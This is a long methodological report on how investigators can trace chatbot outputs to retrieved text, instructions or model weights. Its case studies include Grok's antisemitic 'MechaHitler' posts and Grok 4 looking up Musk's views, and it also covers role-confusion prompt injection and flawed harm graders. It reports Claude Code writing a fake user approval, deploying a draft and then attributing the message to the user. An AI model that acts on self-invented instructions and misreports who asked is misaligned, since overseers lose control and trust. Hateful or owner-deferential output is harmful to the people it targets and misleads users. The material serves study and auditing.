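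This reply mixes material from different places. The accusation came at least partly from an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes as a troll account. The account had called the dead children "future fascists", and Grok put that phrase in quotation marks. The identification was probably wrong because, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, the video was already on TikTok in 2021 and the account seems to have no connection with the girl in it. The remark about the surname appears in neither the question nor the post above it, as Mediaite quotes them.

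In the comments under a post by Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right social network Gab, a user then asked Grok which 20th-century historical figure would be "best suited to deal with this problem". Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". Grok introduced Hitler in response to a question that already presented Jews as a problem to deal with. When someone asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok's answer included rounding people up and putting them in camps.

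Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A few days later, xAI gave a longer explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduces. The company said it had run "multiple ablations", meaning reruns that each leave out part of the instructions, and had found three lines that caused the behavior. The lines described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", instructed it to "Reply to the post just like a human", and instructed it to "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread instead of refusing or answering responsibly.

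Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's statement that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 accidentally restored the old instructions, and that they were live for 16 hours. They would then have been removed at about 3 p.m. on July 8, which roughly fits reports that Grok stopped posting text that afternoon. The start time is harder to check from outside xAI, but anyone with an archive of Grok's posts could look for a similar reply from July 6, which would count against xAI's account.

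Journalists had meanwhile pointed to a different instruction. Over the preceding weekend xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, and it removed that line on July 8. If xAI's later account is right, people who read only the published instructions did not see the lines that caused the harmful output.

Screenshots, at least, document the user posts and Grok's replies. The only source for the ablations is xAI's statement, which gives no rates. It's quite plausible that an instruction to mirror a post's tone would make a bot hateful under hateful posts, but this doesn't explain the first reply very well. "Who is this lady?" is a neutral question, and the sexist comment in the screenshot had nothing to do with Jews, though other posts in the thread may have. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent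 update* reports that Grok also brought up Steinberg unprompted in other posts. The words didn't always come from a thread, either. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that xAI blamed a web search when Grok 4 later gave its surname as "MechaHitler".

A fairer test would vary the instructions and the thread separately. Suppose Grok gave a hateful reply in 40 runs out of 100 with both the three lines and the original thread, in 3 with the lines alone, in 2 with the thread alone, and in 1 with neither. Most of the hateful replies would then depend on the two texts together, so blaming only the users or only the instructions would leave out part of the cause. xAI's statement describes only tests on the instructions.

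Such a test requires rebuilding the thread. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of Grok's replies from March to May 2025, did this on a large scale through X's developer interface. For each reply, the researchers used its reply ID to fetch the post that had tagged Grok, then used that post's reply ID to fetch the post it was responding to. They collected 169,137 complete pairs of request and reply, but had to leave out pairs with a missing post, such as one its author had deleted. Missing posts would be a serious problem for the July incident, because xAI deleted several of Grok's posts and the Steinberg account is gone. Going up only two levels could also miss hateful posts higher in the thread.

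Grok's own explanations can't replace this check. It called the name MechaHitler "pure satire" and the Hitler post "a sarcastic jab at a troll". A chatbot asked about an earlier post generates new text, usually without any record of what caused that post.

A model can sometimes repeat what is in its context. Czopek recounts that in February 2025, users asked Grok to show its reasoning about who spreads the most misinformation on X. The result mentioned an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, then confirmed that an employee had added it. The confirmation matters because models can also make up instructions.

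Another clue to operator text is a theme that keeps appearing in answers to unrelated questions. In May 2025, Grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The conversations had little in common except Grok's instructions, and xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to those instructions. The company didn't explain who made the change or how.

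### Viral posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents (models set up to act on their own over many steps), opened on January 28, 2026. People shared its posts about machine consciousness, a crustacean religion called Crustafarianism and the end of humanity as signs of what AIs would say among themselves.

An MIT Technology Review investigation found that people had made some of the viral posts attributed to agents, according to Business Today (2026). Fortune (2026) reported on a researcher who investigated three of the most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. The security company Wiz found that anyone with some technical skill could get the credentials to pose as any agent, and could edit existing posts. Its researcher Gal Nagli told Fortune that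 nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a post.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. The software behind most agents wakes them on a schedule, every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

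Gaps between posts of 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.1. Gaps of 12 minutes, 18 minutes, 30 minutes and 15 hours give a CoV well above 1, which suggests that somebody was prompting the agent by hand. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a CoV above 1 as human-influenced.

Li then looked for the first account to post each of six viral themes and found none that was clearly autonomous. The consciousness posts, the religion and the cryptocurrency promotion began with irregular accounts. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account with a CoV of 0.88, in the ambiguous range. Li still attributed that theme to humans, because its share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after a 44-hour shutdown that forced operators to reconnect their agents. In the version of the study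 that Complex quoted, Li was more cautious, tracing three of the six themes to irregular accounts, classing one as mixed, and leaving two unclassified because there was too little posting history.

This is decent evidence that people were involved, but it doesn't prove that they wrote the posts. An unreliable server could also make an agent post irregularly, and internet crazes fade even without a shutdown. The study's main check on the method is its finding that human-operated agents came back first after the shutdown, but elsewhere the study attributes a rise in regular posting to scheduled agents resuming before their operators returned. The two statements cover different time windows, but it is hard to see how both explanations could be right.

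The study's clearest link between agents' output and supplied text is the phrase "my human", which agents used for their owners. Some readers thought it sounded like a sign of a relationship, but the phrase appeared in the instructions that Moltbook gave to every agent. An investigator can check this by reading the instruction file, which also suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

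Even when an agent writes its own posts, its owner has usually written a personality for it in a file called SOUL.md. An MIT Technology Review article shared in *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) called the bot-written posts "more puppetry than autonomy". That may be a slight overstatement, because owners contribute very different amounts to the posts. One owner might type a manifesto, another might tell the agent to write one, and a third might only describe the agent as "curious about philosophy" and give it no further instructions. An investigator could distinguish these cases using the SOUL.md file and the owner's log of prompts, and could rerun the agent with a bland personality to see how much the file contributed.

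### Using words and mentioning them

Finding out who supplied the words doesn't settle whether the model did anything wrong with them. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) gives the example that "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" only mentions it, as does a report that Dan said "bananas". Quotation marks are a helpful sign of a mention, but they don't determine whether a word is being mentioned.

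Suppose the letter the shopkeeper wants translated says, "Pay by Friday or I will burn down your shop." A faithful translation only mentions the threat, even without quotation marks or "the letter says", because the request for a translation makes clear whose words they are. The investigator should check the translation against the letter. If the letter said only "Pay by Friday or you'll be sorry", the model added the threat of arson.

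A summary can also fail by repeating a quoted insult as its own description. For example, an article might report that a councilor called refugees "vermin" and that other councilors condemned this. If a chatbot's summary reads "The council discussed the vermin arriving in town", the word came from the article, but the summary no longer attributes it to the councilor. As with a label on satire, the model is at fault only if the quotation marks were in the text it received.

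Suppose a user pastes a rant about cyclists and asks what the chatbot thinks of it. The chatbot replies with three more sentences in the same style, including an insult that isn't in the rant. This is triggered output, because the chatbot itself uses the abusive language and the content of the new sentences came from its weights. If the user had asked it to continue the rant as a villain's speech in a novel, the chatbot would still have composed the insult, but the villain would be the one using it. Grok's remark about the surname is closest to the reply about cyclists, if xAI's account of the thread's influence is correct.

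### What OpenAI's rules say about quoted text

OpenAI treats quoted text mainly as a question of whose instructions the model should follow. The October 2025 Model Spec ranks OpenAI's instructions above developers' and developers' above users'. Quoted text, tool results and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority by default. So if a user asks for a summary of an email that contains "Reply to this with a death threat", the model should treat that sentence as information, not a request.

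Ordinary text in the user's message carries the user's authority. If someone pastes an email without quotation marks or an introduction, the model has to infer which parts are instructions. An investigator should preserve the original message's formatting, since tidying it could change the result.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then. An edition from December 2025 added principles for users under 18, and one from October 29, 2026 reorganized the guidance around five values. OpenAI's announcement of the 2026 edition, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, puts more weight on understanding what people intend when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new edition also has an updated chain of command, according to Newsroom America. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with an older one and found the two "philosophically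 and practically similar", so quoted text probably still has no authority by default. Someone judging an output should use the wording in force when it was produced.

The rule is about obeying quoted text, so it doesn't forbid a model to translate a threat. It also describes what OpenAI wants its models to do, and OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 edition that they didn't fully do it. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) suggests how far models in general can depart from such a ranking. The researchers placed conflicting instructions inside realistic material, including an operator's prompt of about 200 words, a user's request, a file and a page of notes. In 25 of 26 combinations of model and thinking setting, the model followed the later instruction more than half the time. Rerunning the same texts in a different order may therefore produce a different answer.

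### Graders that count quotations as harm

Researchers often use a second language model, called a judge or grader, to score outputs for harmfulness, because there are too many for people to read. A judge that doesn't separate the user's words from the model's can make the model look much worse than it is.

*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that one judge gave a set of harmful answers an average score of 4.014, lower than its scores for irrelevant answers and for answers that repeated the user's prompt. A different judge, instructed to disregard disclaimers and to score irrelevant answers as refusals, correctly ranked the harmful answers higher.

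Clear instructions may help with quotations too. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), the researchers told their judge that an answer which only restates or quotes a harmful request is safe unless it adds usable help. On 624 examples that they had reviewed themselves, the judge wrongly flagged 6 of 258 safe answers and missed 3 of 366 harmful ones. They didn't report the same test without the instruction about quotations, so it's unclear how much the instruction helped.

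It also helps to know who is speaking. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) used language models to classify posts from Facebook and Telegram. Adding each poster's name and account handle reduced false alarms about newspapers reporting on antisemitism and people criticizing it. A judge that sees only a chatbot's reply lacks the same kind of information.

A report's count of "hateful outputs" depends on what text the judge saw. A quick check is to take 50 of the flagged outputs, cross out everything that also appears in the user's message, and read what remains. If nothing remains in most of them, the judge was mainly grading text that users wrote.

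### Models that confuse who said what

Models can also lose track of who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) argues that they infer this largely from a text's style and position, even when these conflict with its label, a weakness that instructions planted in web pages can exploit. In the researchers' measurements, unlabeled text near the start of the context looked more like a system message to the models than a real one that came later.

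Tracing text to its source is harder in conversations among several people. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a test of how well models use everyday material, found that role confusion was the most common kind of error in the group conversations it examined. In one example, Alice had created a chat channel about recipes and gardening and written its rules, but Clara made the final decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook Alice for the person in charge. A similar mistake in a heated thread could lead a model to attribute one person's threat to someone else.

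A model may even reply as if it were someone in the user's story. The training method in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), meant to make models less likely to side with the user, sometimes produced a model that did this. If a user describes a fight with a furious brother and the reply begins "I never want to see you again", the model may be replying as the brother. An extra round of training made such replies much rarer.

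Sometimes the model wrote the words that seem to come from the user. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to list the five worst typos in a draft article. It listed them, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft. When Dwyer questioned this, Claude replied that he had written the message. In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) argues that this is a separate fault from ordinary hallucination.

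Young similarly reported on the forum LessWrong that Claude Code, while monitoring training runs on its own, sometimes wrote itself a message that began with the label for a human speaker, then followed the instructions in it. These are individual users' reports, so they don't show how often this happens. But they mean that a log in which "the user" asks for something alarming doesn't prove that a person asked for it. The investigator needs a record of what the person typed, such as the input log of the program they were using.

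## Rerunning the case with retrieval removed, frozen or replaced

Once the investigator has saved the conversation and the retrieved pages, they can test whether a suspect page caused the output. They ask the same question many times under five conditions, or arms, and compare how often the output appears.

### The five arms

1. The live product, with the original question in a new chat each time. This gives the rate at which users would see the output now.
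2. A search-off run, which gives the rate without any web text.
3. A frozen-page run, in which the model gets saved copies of the pages it originally retrieved, so changes to the web can't affect the result.
4. The same frozen pages, except that a neutral page on the same topic replaces the suspect page. It should be about as long as the original and have the same position in the results.
5. The frozen pages given to another model, to find out whether the first model is unusual.

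The most informative comparison is between a run with all the frozen pages and a run with only the suspect page removed, because nothing else differs. Changing a single fact in that page is a finer version of the same test.

The replacement has to be on the same topic because an unrelated page can exaggerate the effect. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) put harmful questions to five open models with different sets of Wikipedia articles. Gemma-3-12B gave the harmful answer to 25.7% of the questions with no articles and 74.9% when one of the articles contained the answer. The rate was 8.7% with articles that were on the topic but lacked the answer, and 2.0% with random harmless articles.

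Swapping the page can't replace the search-off run, as these figures also show. Gemma could answer about a quarter of the questions from its weights, but it rarely did so when given articles that lacked the answer. A rate near zero after the swap therefore doesn't prove that the weights lack the content.

The closest published match to the whole design is probably *Retrieved but Not Read*, by Walters, Chen and Toni (2026). They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and six configurations of open models on facts that had changed since training, such as which club a footballer plays for. Luna answered with no tools, with live search and with frozen search results, and the open models got the same frozen results. They also put the relevant page directly into the prompt of three open models, but they didn't swap one page for another.

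Their frozen search tool returned the same ten results for every query. Each result had a title, an address and a snippet (a short extract from the page), and the model could open pages from a saved collection. An investigator should also save both the list of results and the pages, because a model may read only the snippets. Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its live searches, compared with 9.9% of its searches with the frozen results.

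The other models also differed in how many pages they opened. With the same frozen results, gpt-oss-120b opened no pages in 2.6% of cases, while qwen3-8b opened none in 76.0%. If two models respond differently to the same frozen results, the investigator should check which pages each one opened before concluding that one is more easily misled.

### Why repeating the live product is not enough

Getting the same alarming answer from a chatbot 50 times out of 50 doesn't show where the answer came from. The search engine may have returned the same joke page every time, or the model may have learned the joke in training.

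The live rate depends on three quantities:

live rate = *r* × *f* + (1 − *r*) × *g*

Here *r* is the share of live runs in which the suspect page reaches the context, *f* is the rate of the output when the page is there, and *g* is the rate when it isn't. A live rate of 76% could mean that the output depends entirely on the page (*r* = 0.8, *f* = 0.95, *g* = 0) or that the page is irrelevant (*f* = *g* = 0.76). More live runs make the 76% more precise, but they can't distinguish these explanations. The frozen-page run estimates *f*, the swapped-page run estimates *g*, and *r* comes from the logs of the live runs.

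Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, ran into this limit with 60,000 live answers. They put each of 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times for Germany and 50 times for the United States. When they asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never listed it. The repetition shows that the systems differ, but the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't separate the effects of retrieval from those of generation, or from those of experiments the companies might have been running on users.

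A changed answer doesn't prove that the search results changed. Two answers to the same question named a different first item 32% of the time, and ChatGPT's lists differed somewhat even when it had used the same search query and cited the same sites.

Some live runs may not search at all. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) repeated questions about products and services in *Don't Measure Once*, and only 42.2% of ChatGPT's answers cited any source. Among the answers from all four systems that cited sources, two runs of the same question within a day shared on average only 32–43% of their combined sources, depending on the subject.

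An investigator who has the queries and pages from every live run can compare the runs that retrieved the suspect page with those that didn't. This is weaker evidence than swapping the page, because the runs that retrieved it may also have used a different query or retrieved different pages alongside it.

### What the results support

The table covers the clearest patterns. "High" and "near 0" are relative, and real results will often fall in between.

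| Live | Search-off | Frozen | Page swapped | Other model | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near 0 | High | Near 0 | High | The page causes the output, and not only in this model |
| High | Near 0 | High | Near 0 | Near 0 | The page causes the output in this model, but the other model resists it |
| High | Near 0 | High | High | Any | Another retrieved page, or something else that accompanies search, causes the output |
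| High | High | High | High | Any | The output is unprompted, and comes from the weights or from text present in every arm |
| High | High | High | Near 0 | Any | The model can produce the output without the page, but the neutral page suppresses it |
| High | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Any | The frozen run lacks something that the live product had |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | High | Near 0 | Any | The page can cause the output, but the live product no longer retrieves it or now handles it differently |
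| Near 0 | High | Near 0 | Near 0 | Any | Search corrects something in the weights |

Both copied and triggered output disappear when the page does, so the investigator has to compare the wording with the page to distinguish them.

Search can correct a model's errors. For example, Walters and colleagues asked models to check 50 claims that an athlete still played for a former club. Gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated claim 25 times when given no evidence, 14 times when given the frozen search results, and never when the prompt included the athlete's current Wikipedia page.

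Search had the opposite effect on qwen3-8b. It endorsed the outdated claim in 1 of 50 attempts with no evidence and in 16 of 49 with the search results. The old club appeared in the snippets for 33 of the 47 sports facts in the main study, so the model may have taken it from them. Even with the current page in the prompt, it endorsed the old club in 8 of 49 attempts.

The last column of the table needs its own control. If another model produces the output in 60% of runs with the frozen pages, the investigator also needs to know how often it does so with the swapped page, because the second model might have learned the same joke in training.

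### A worked example with invented counts

Suppose a chatbot tells someone with hiccups to hold their breath until they faint. The suspect page is a joke post on a forum, and the neutral replacement is an ordinary health page about hiccups. The investigator runs each arm 50 times. All the counts here are made up.

| Arm | Runs with the advice | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live product | 38 of 50 | 76% | 63–86% |
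| Search-off | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0–7% |
| Frozen pages | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–90% |
| Joke page swapped | 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.4–10% |
| Frozen pages, other model | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46–72% |

The intervals give a range of plausible values for each true rate. The simplest textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails for the search-off run because it gives 0 ± 0, as if 50 runs had proved that the advice could never appear. The table uses the Wilson interval, which works better near 0% and 100%:

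[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The effect of the joke page is the frozen rate minus the swapped rate, 82 − 2 = 80 percentage points. A standard method due to the statistician Robert Newcombe combines the two Wilson intervals to give an interval for this difference. The lower end is

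(*p*₁ − *p*₂) − √((*p*₁ − *l*₁)² + (*u*₂ − *p*₂)²)

where *l*₁ is the lower end of the first arm's interval and *u*₂ is the upper end of the second's. This gives 0.80 − √(0.128² + 0.085²), or about 65 points. The upper end uses the opposite ends of the two intervals and comes to 88 points.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen pages minus joke page swapped | 80 points | 65 to 88 |
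| Live product minus search-off | 76 points | 61 to 86 |
| Frozen pages minus live product | 6 points | −10 to 22 |
| Frozen pages minus other model | 22 points | 4 to 38 |

The joke page clearly causes most of the advice. The frozen run reproduces the live product reasonably well, although the interval includes a difference of 20 points. The other model seems less susceptible, but the gap could be anywhere from trivial to large.

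The formula for the live rate provides another check. With *f* = 0.82 and *g* = 0.02, a live rate of 0.76 implies that the joke page reached the context in about nine out of ten live runs. If the page appears in the logs of only half the live runs, something is wrong with the frozen run or another live page contains the same joke.

The single case after the swap is also worth checking. It may be a grading mistake, or one of the other frozen pages may repeat the joke.

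The search-off result of 0 in 50 doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is *q*, the probability of seeing no cases in *n* runs is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound is the value of *q* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05, so *q* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

For 50 runs this "rule of three" gives 6%, and the exact answer is 5.8%. The table has 7% because a Wilson interval allows for error in both directions. So the chatbot might still give the advice without search in one conversation out of 20. It would take about 300 runs, all without the advice, to bring the bound down to 1%.

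Fifty runs per arm is plenty for a difference this large, but smaller differences need more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 40% and 20%, the investigator needs about 80 runs per arm. Detecting a difference between 5% and 1% takes about 280. All these runs test one wording of one question, so even 280 of them can't show how the model handles other medical questions.

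### Grok 4's surname

In July 2025, soon after the "MechaHitler" posts, users asked xAI's Grok 4 Heavy to "return your surname and no other text". It answered "Hitler". TechIssuesToday (2025) reported that Riley Goodside posted a screen recording of the same answer in five separate chats, and that others confirmed it. Some users got "smith", "4" or "none" instead, and some got "Hitler" from the regular Grok 4.

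Five out of five is decent evidence that the answer was common for Goodside at the time. If the true rate had been 50%, five in a row would have happened only about 3% of the time. The reports don't show how common the answer was among users in general, because someone who got "none" had less reason to post it.

xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, was that Grok has no surname, "so it searches the internet leading to undesirable results". The company said the searches had picked up a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". This is plausible, since the meme was only days old and almost certainly too recent to be in Grok 4's weights. The model would still have had to turn "MechaHitler" into a surname, so the answer was an inference from the meme and not a straightforward copy.

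One user's screenshot of Grok's reasoning is evidence that search was involved, because it included the line "Recent X posts show Grok 4 Heavy replying 'Hitler' when asked for its surname". But those posts described earlier answers, so they couldn't have caused the first one. As with the pizza glue, reports of the output had become a source for it. Tests run after the story spread were therefore not independent replications, since each new post could make the next "Hitler" answer more likely.

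All the public tests used the live product. Nobody outside xAI seems to have published a run with search turned off, which would have shown whether Grok ever gave the answer without the posts. It also seems that nobody has saved the posts and replaced the meme with, say, posts about Grok 4's price. TechIssuesToday found a couple of screenshots of other models giving the same answer, but these don't count as the other-model arm, because those models may have searched and found the same meme or had different instructions, and a screenshot of the answer shows neither.

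Outsiders would have had trouble building a faithful frozen-page run because they couldn't give the model the same instructions along with the saved posts. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison (2025) passed on a user's report that Grok 4 Heavy, unlike the regular Grok 4, had measures to stop it from revealing its instructions.

xAI then changed those it used for regular Grok 4. According to Willison, the new text told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases. If the answer disappeared afterwards, that would fit xAI's account, but it wouldn't be a clean search-off result. The new instruction restricted the search and also told Grok what to think of anything it found.

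### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

In the same week, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinion before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for posts "from:elonmusk" that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

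Willison saved a link to the full record of Grok's searches, which is much better evidence than the answer alone. Grok could have arrived at "Israel" in many ways, but the record shows whose opinion it looked up before answering.

Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025) reports that TechCrunch reproduced the behavior on several contentious subjects, and quotes a line from Grok's reasoning, "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". But Willison found one report in which Grok had instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

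The wording of the question seemed to matter too. When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok ran five searches, ignored the request for a one-word answer and wrote a long comparison of both sides. This suggests that asking for Grok's own opinion set off the Musk searches. But this was a single run of the new wording, so the difference could have been chance.

In this case the retrieved text can't explain the whole behavior. Grok searched for Musk's views before it had read any of his posts, and the user hadn't mentioned him. Willison got Grok to print its instructions, including those for its search tool, and they didn't mention him either. They told Grok to search for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, which explains why it searched but not why it searched for Musk's views. Willison's best guess was that Grok knew xAI had built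 it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI later gave much the same explanation, saying the model searched for the views of Musk or the company "to align itself with the company".

Choosing to search for someone's opinion is therefore itself a disposition. A testable version of this claim is that when a user asks Grok 4 for its own view on a contested subject and it can search X, it looks up Musk's view in some share of runs. To measure that share, the investigator would count the search queries as well as the final answers.

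An investigator who looked only at the answers would miss this disposition in the frozen-page run, because the model gets Musk's posts whatever it searches for. Swapping the posts for ones that take the opposite side would show whether Grok's answer follows Musk. If the answer flipped, the position came from the posts, but the deference to Musk would still come from Grok. Nobody seems to have published either test, or a run with search turned off to show which side Grok takes on its own. It would also be useful to give other models the same search tool and see whether they look up their own companies' executives.

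eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that when the news agency AFP asked Grok about New York's mayoral election, the chatbot found no recent posts by Musk on the subject but still warned that some of the candidate Zohran Mamdani's policies "could conflict with Elon's vision". Grok was applying an assumed version of Musk's outlook without a recent post to copy. In most of AFP's tests, it didn't refer to Musk at all.

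AFP also asked Grok whether it had instructions to consult Musk's opinions, and it answered no. That may well have been true, since a model can have this tendency without an instruction. Willison thought there was a good chance the behavior was unintended. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that xAI had changed the instructions to stop it. The new instructions required answers to come from "independent analysis", so anyone who repeats Willison's question now is testing a system with different instructions.

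### A changed search index, model or set of instructions

Delay can make a case harder to rerun even when no company has deliberately fixed anything. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) measured which pages within a website AI systems cited most and how long that pattern lasted. Within a two-week period, 63–67% of the pattern was repeatable. Two weeks later, ChatGPT's citations retained 40% of it and Perplexity's 22%. After ten weeks, the figures were 14% and zero. An investigator who starts two months late may find that the live product never retrieves the suspect page.

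An answer can also stay much the same when its sources change. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated its searches about two months apart and found that the answers covered largely the same topics, even though the retrieved websites had changed. So getting the same answer in a later rerun doesn't show that the page retrieved the first time caused both answers.

Companies also change models without changing their names. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested the same API endpoint two months apart and found a complete reversal in behavior. If a company offers a dated version of a model, the investigator should use it and record the date.

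It also helps to alternate the arms instead of finishing one before starting the next. If an investigator does all the live runs on Monday and all the search-off runs on Thursday, an update on Wednesday could look like the effect of search.

### The product and its programming interface

Testing with frozen pages usually requires the company's programming interface, or API, which lets a developer's software call the model directly. The API may behave differently from the app the original user used.

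Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat product. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, but some gaps were much larger. On a test of whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story, Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided doing so 72.6% of the time through the API and 44.2% in the chat product. The researchers turned off web search where they could, so search is unlikely to explain most of the difference. They couldn't confirm that the API and the chat product used exactly the same model.

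Copying the product's instructions into the API barely helped when Wang and colleagues tried it. The average size of the gap went from 6.5 to 6.4 points, though they used publicly circulated versions of the instructions, which may have been incomplete or out of date. There is also no fixed correction to apply, since Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better.

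ChatGPT and the API can also retrieve different pages. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 health questions with search on. Repeated answers through the same route shared 17–18% of their combined cited pages, while an answer from ChatGPT and one from the API shared 10.9%.

These problems matter less when comparing the frozen pages with the swapped page, because both runs go through the API. The investigator can use that comparison to establish that the page affects the model, then check separately whether the frozen rate is close to the live one. If the rates are far apart, the size of the effect in the API may not apply to the product.

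How the pages enter the context also affects the output. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* compared models that fetched a page with models that got the same saved text in the prompt, inside the tags that normally mark tool results. In 8 of 9 models, the answers were more harmful when the model fetched the page itself. So if the original pages came through a working search tool, the frozen ones should too.

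Pasting a saved page into the chat box makes the page part of the user's message. The chat product may also convert the pasted text into a file attachment. Wang and colleagues had to avoid pasting because one product did this with long prompts.

### Search-off modes that alter more than search

Turning off search removes every retrieved page, not just the suspect one. It may also remove the instructions that go with the search tool, or switch the user to a different model. A product may also have several kinds of search. Grok 4 searched X and the web separately, so turning off only one would have left the other running.

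Some products don't let users turn off web search. Wang and colleagues couldn't disable it in Gemini, so they began each question with "Please do not use web search." That adds a sentence to the context, and the model might search anyway. Even a small addition can have a large effect. Without search, Luna endorsed false claims 17.5 points less often when Walters and colleagues required a fixed final line that allowed "cannot verify" as an answer. If investigators have to add a sentence to one arm, they should add it to the others where they can, and check the logs to confirm that the model followed it.

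*Scam2Prompt* (2025) measured how often code written by models contained malicious web addresses. The rate was 50.04% without search and 29.41% with it. However, the models with search were also told to check whether the addresses in their code were unsafe, so some of the improvement may have come from that instruction. A run with the instruction but no search would have helped to separate the two effects.

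If the investigator controls the search tool, it is cleaner to leave search on and have it return an empty list, because the instructions and the model then stay the same. However, a model that searches and finds nothing may become more cautious than one that never searched. If the output is absent with search off but appears with an empty list, the search setting itself contributed to it, and no web page caused it.

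## Measuring how far an answer depended on a source

Removing a page from the context works best when nothing else could have supplied the claim, but many claims could have come from either the page or the model's training. A chatbot will very likely give Claude Shannon's birth date correctly with or without the Wikipedia page in its context. Removing the page therefore barely changes the answer, even though the model may have read the date from the page when it was there. To find out, the investigator has to change the date on the page so that it differs from the one the model learned in training.

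### Changing one value

In value substitution, the investigator changes one distinctive fact throughout the saved page, asks the question again and checks which value comes back.

The eighth of a cup in the pizza glue advice is a suitable fact to change, because it appears in both the AI Overview and the Reddit comment. According to Foodie's *PSA — Please Don't Use Glue To Make Cheese Stick To Pizza*, upvotes had put that comment at the top of its thread. The investigator can change 1/8 cup to 1/6 cup in a saved copy of the thread. If the answer then recommends 1/6 cup, the quantity came from the thread. If it still recommends 1/8 cup, the quantity came from the model's weights or from a part of the context the investigator forgot to edit. An answer with both quantities, or neither, is inconclusive.

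The new value should be believable but unlikely to be the model's own guess. A model making up glue advice might well choose 1/4 cup, so getting 1/4 cup back would be weaker evidence than getting 1/6. The investigator also has to change every version of the old value, including "an eighth of a cup", "2 tablespoons" and any reply in the thread that quotes the comment.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 44 of 50 runs return 1/6 cup, 4 return the original 1/8 cup and 2 give no quantity. The original value then appears in 8% of the 48 runs with a clear result (95% interval 3–20%). The model usually takes the quantity from the page, but it sometimes gives 1/8 cup even though the page contradicts it.

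This tests only where the quantity came from. The model could have learned in training that people joke about putting glue on pizza, and then read the amount off the page. To test whether the idea also came from the page, the investigator could change "glue" to "hair gel" throughout the thread and see which one the answer recommends.

It is too late to run this test properly on the original case. Current models have almost certainly learned the 1/8 cup figure from the widespread news coverage, so getting the same figure from one of them would be little evidence about the model Google used in May 2024. Only Google could repeat the test with that model.

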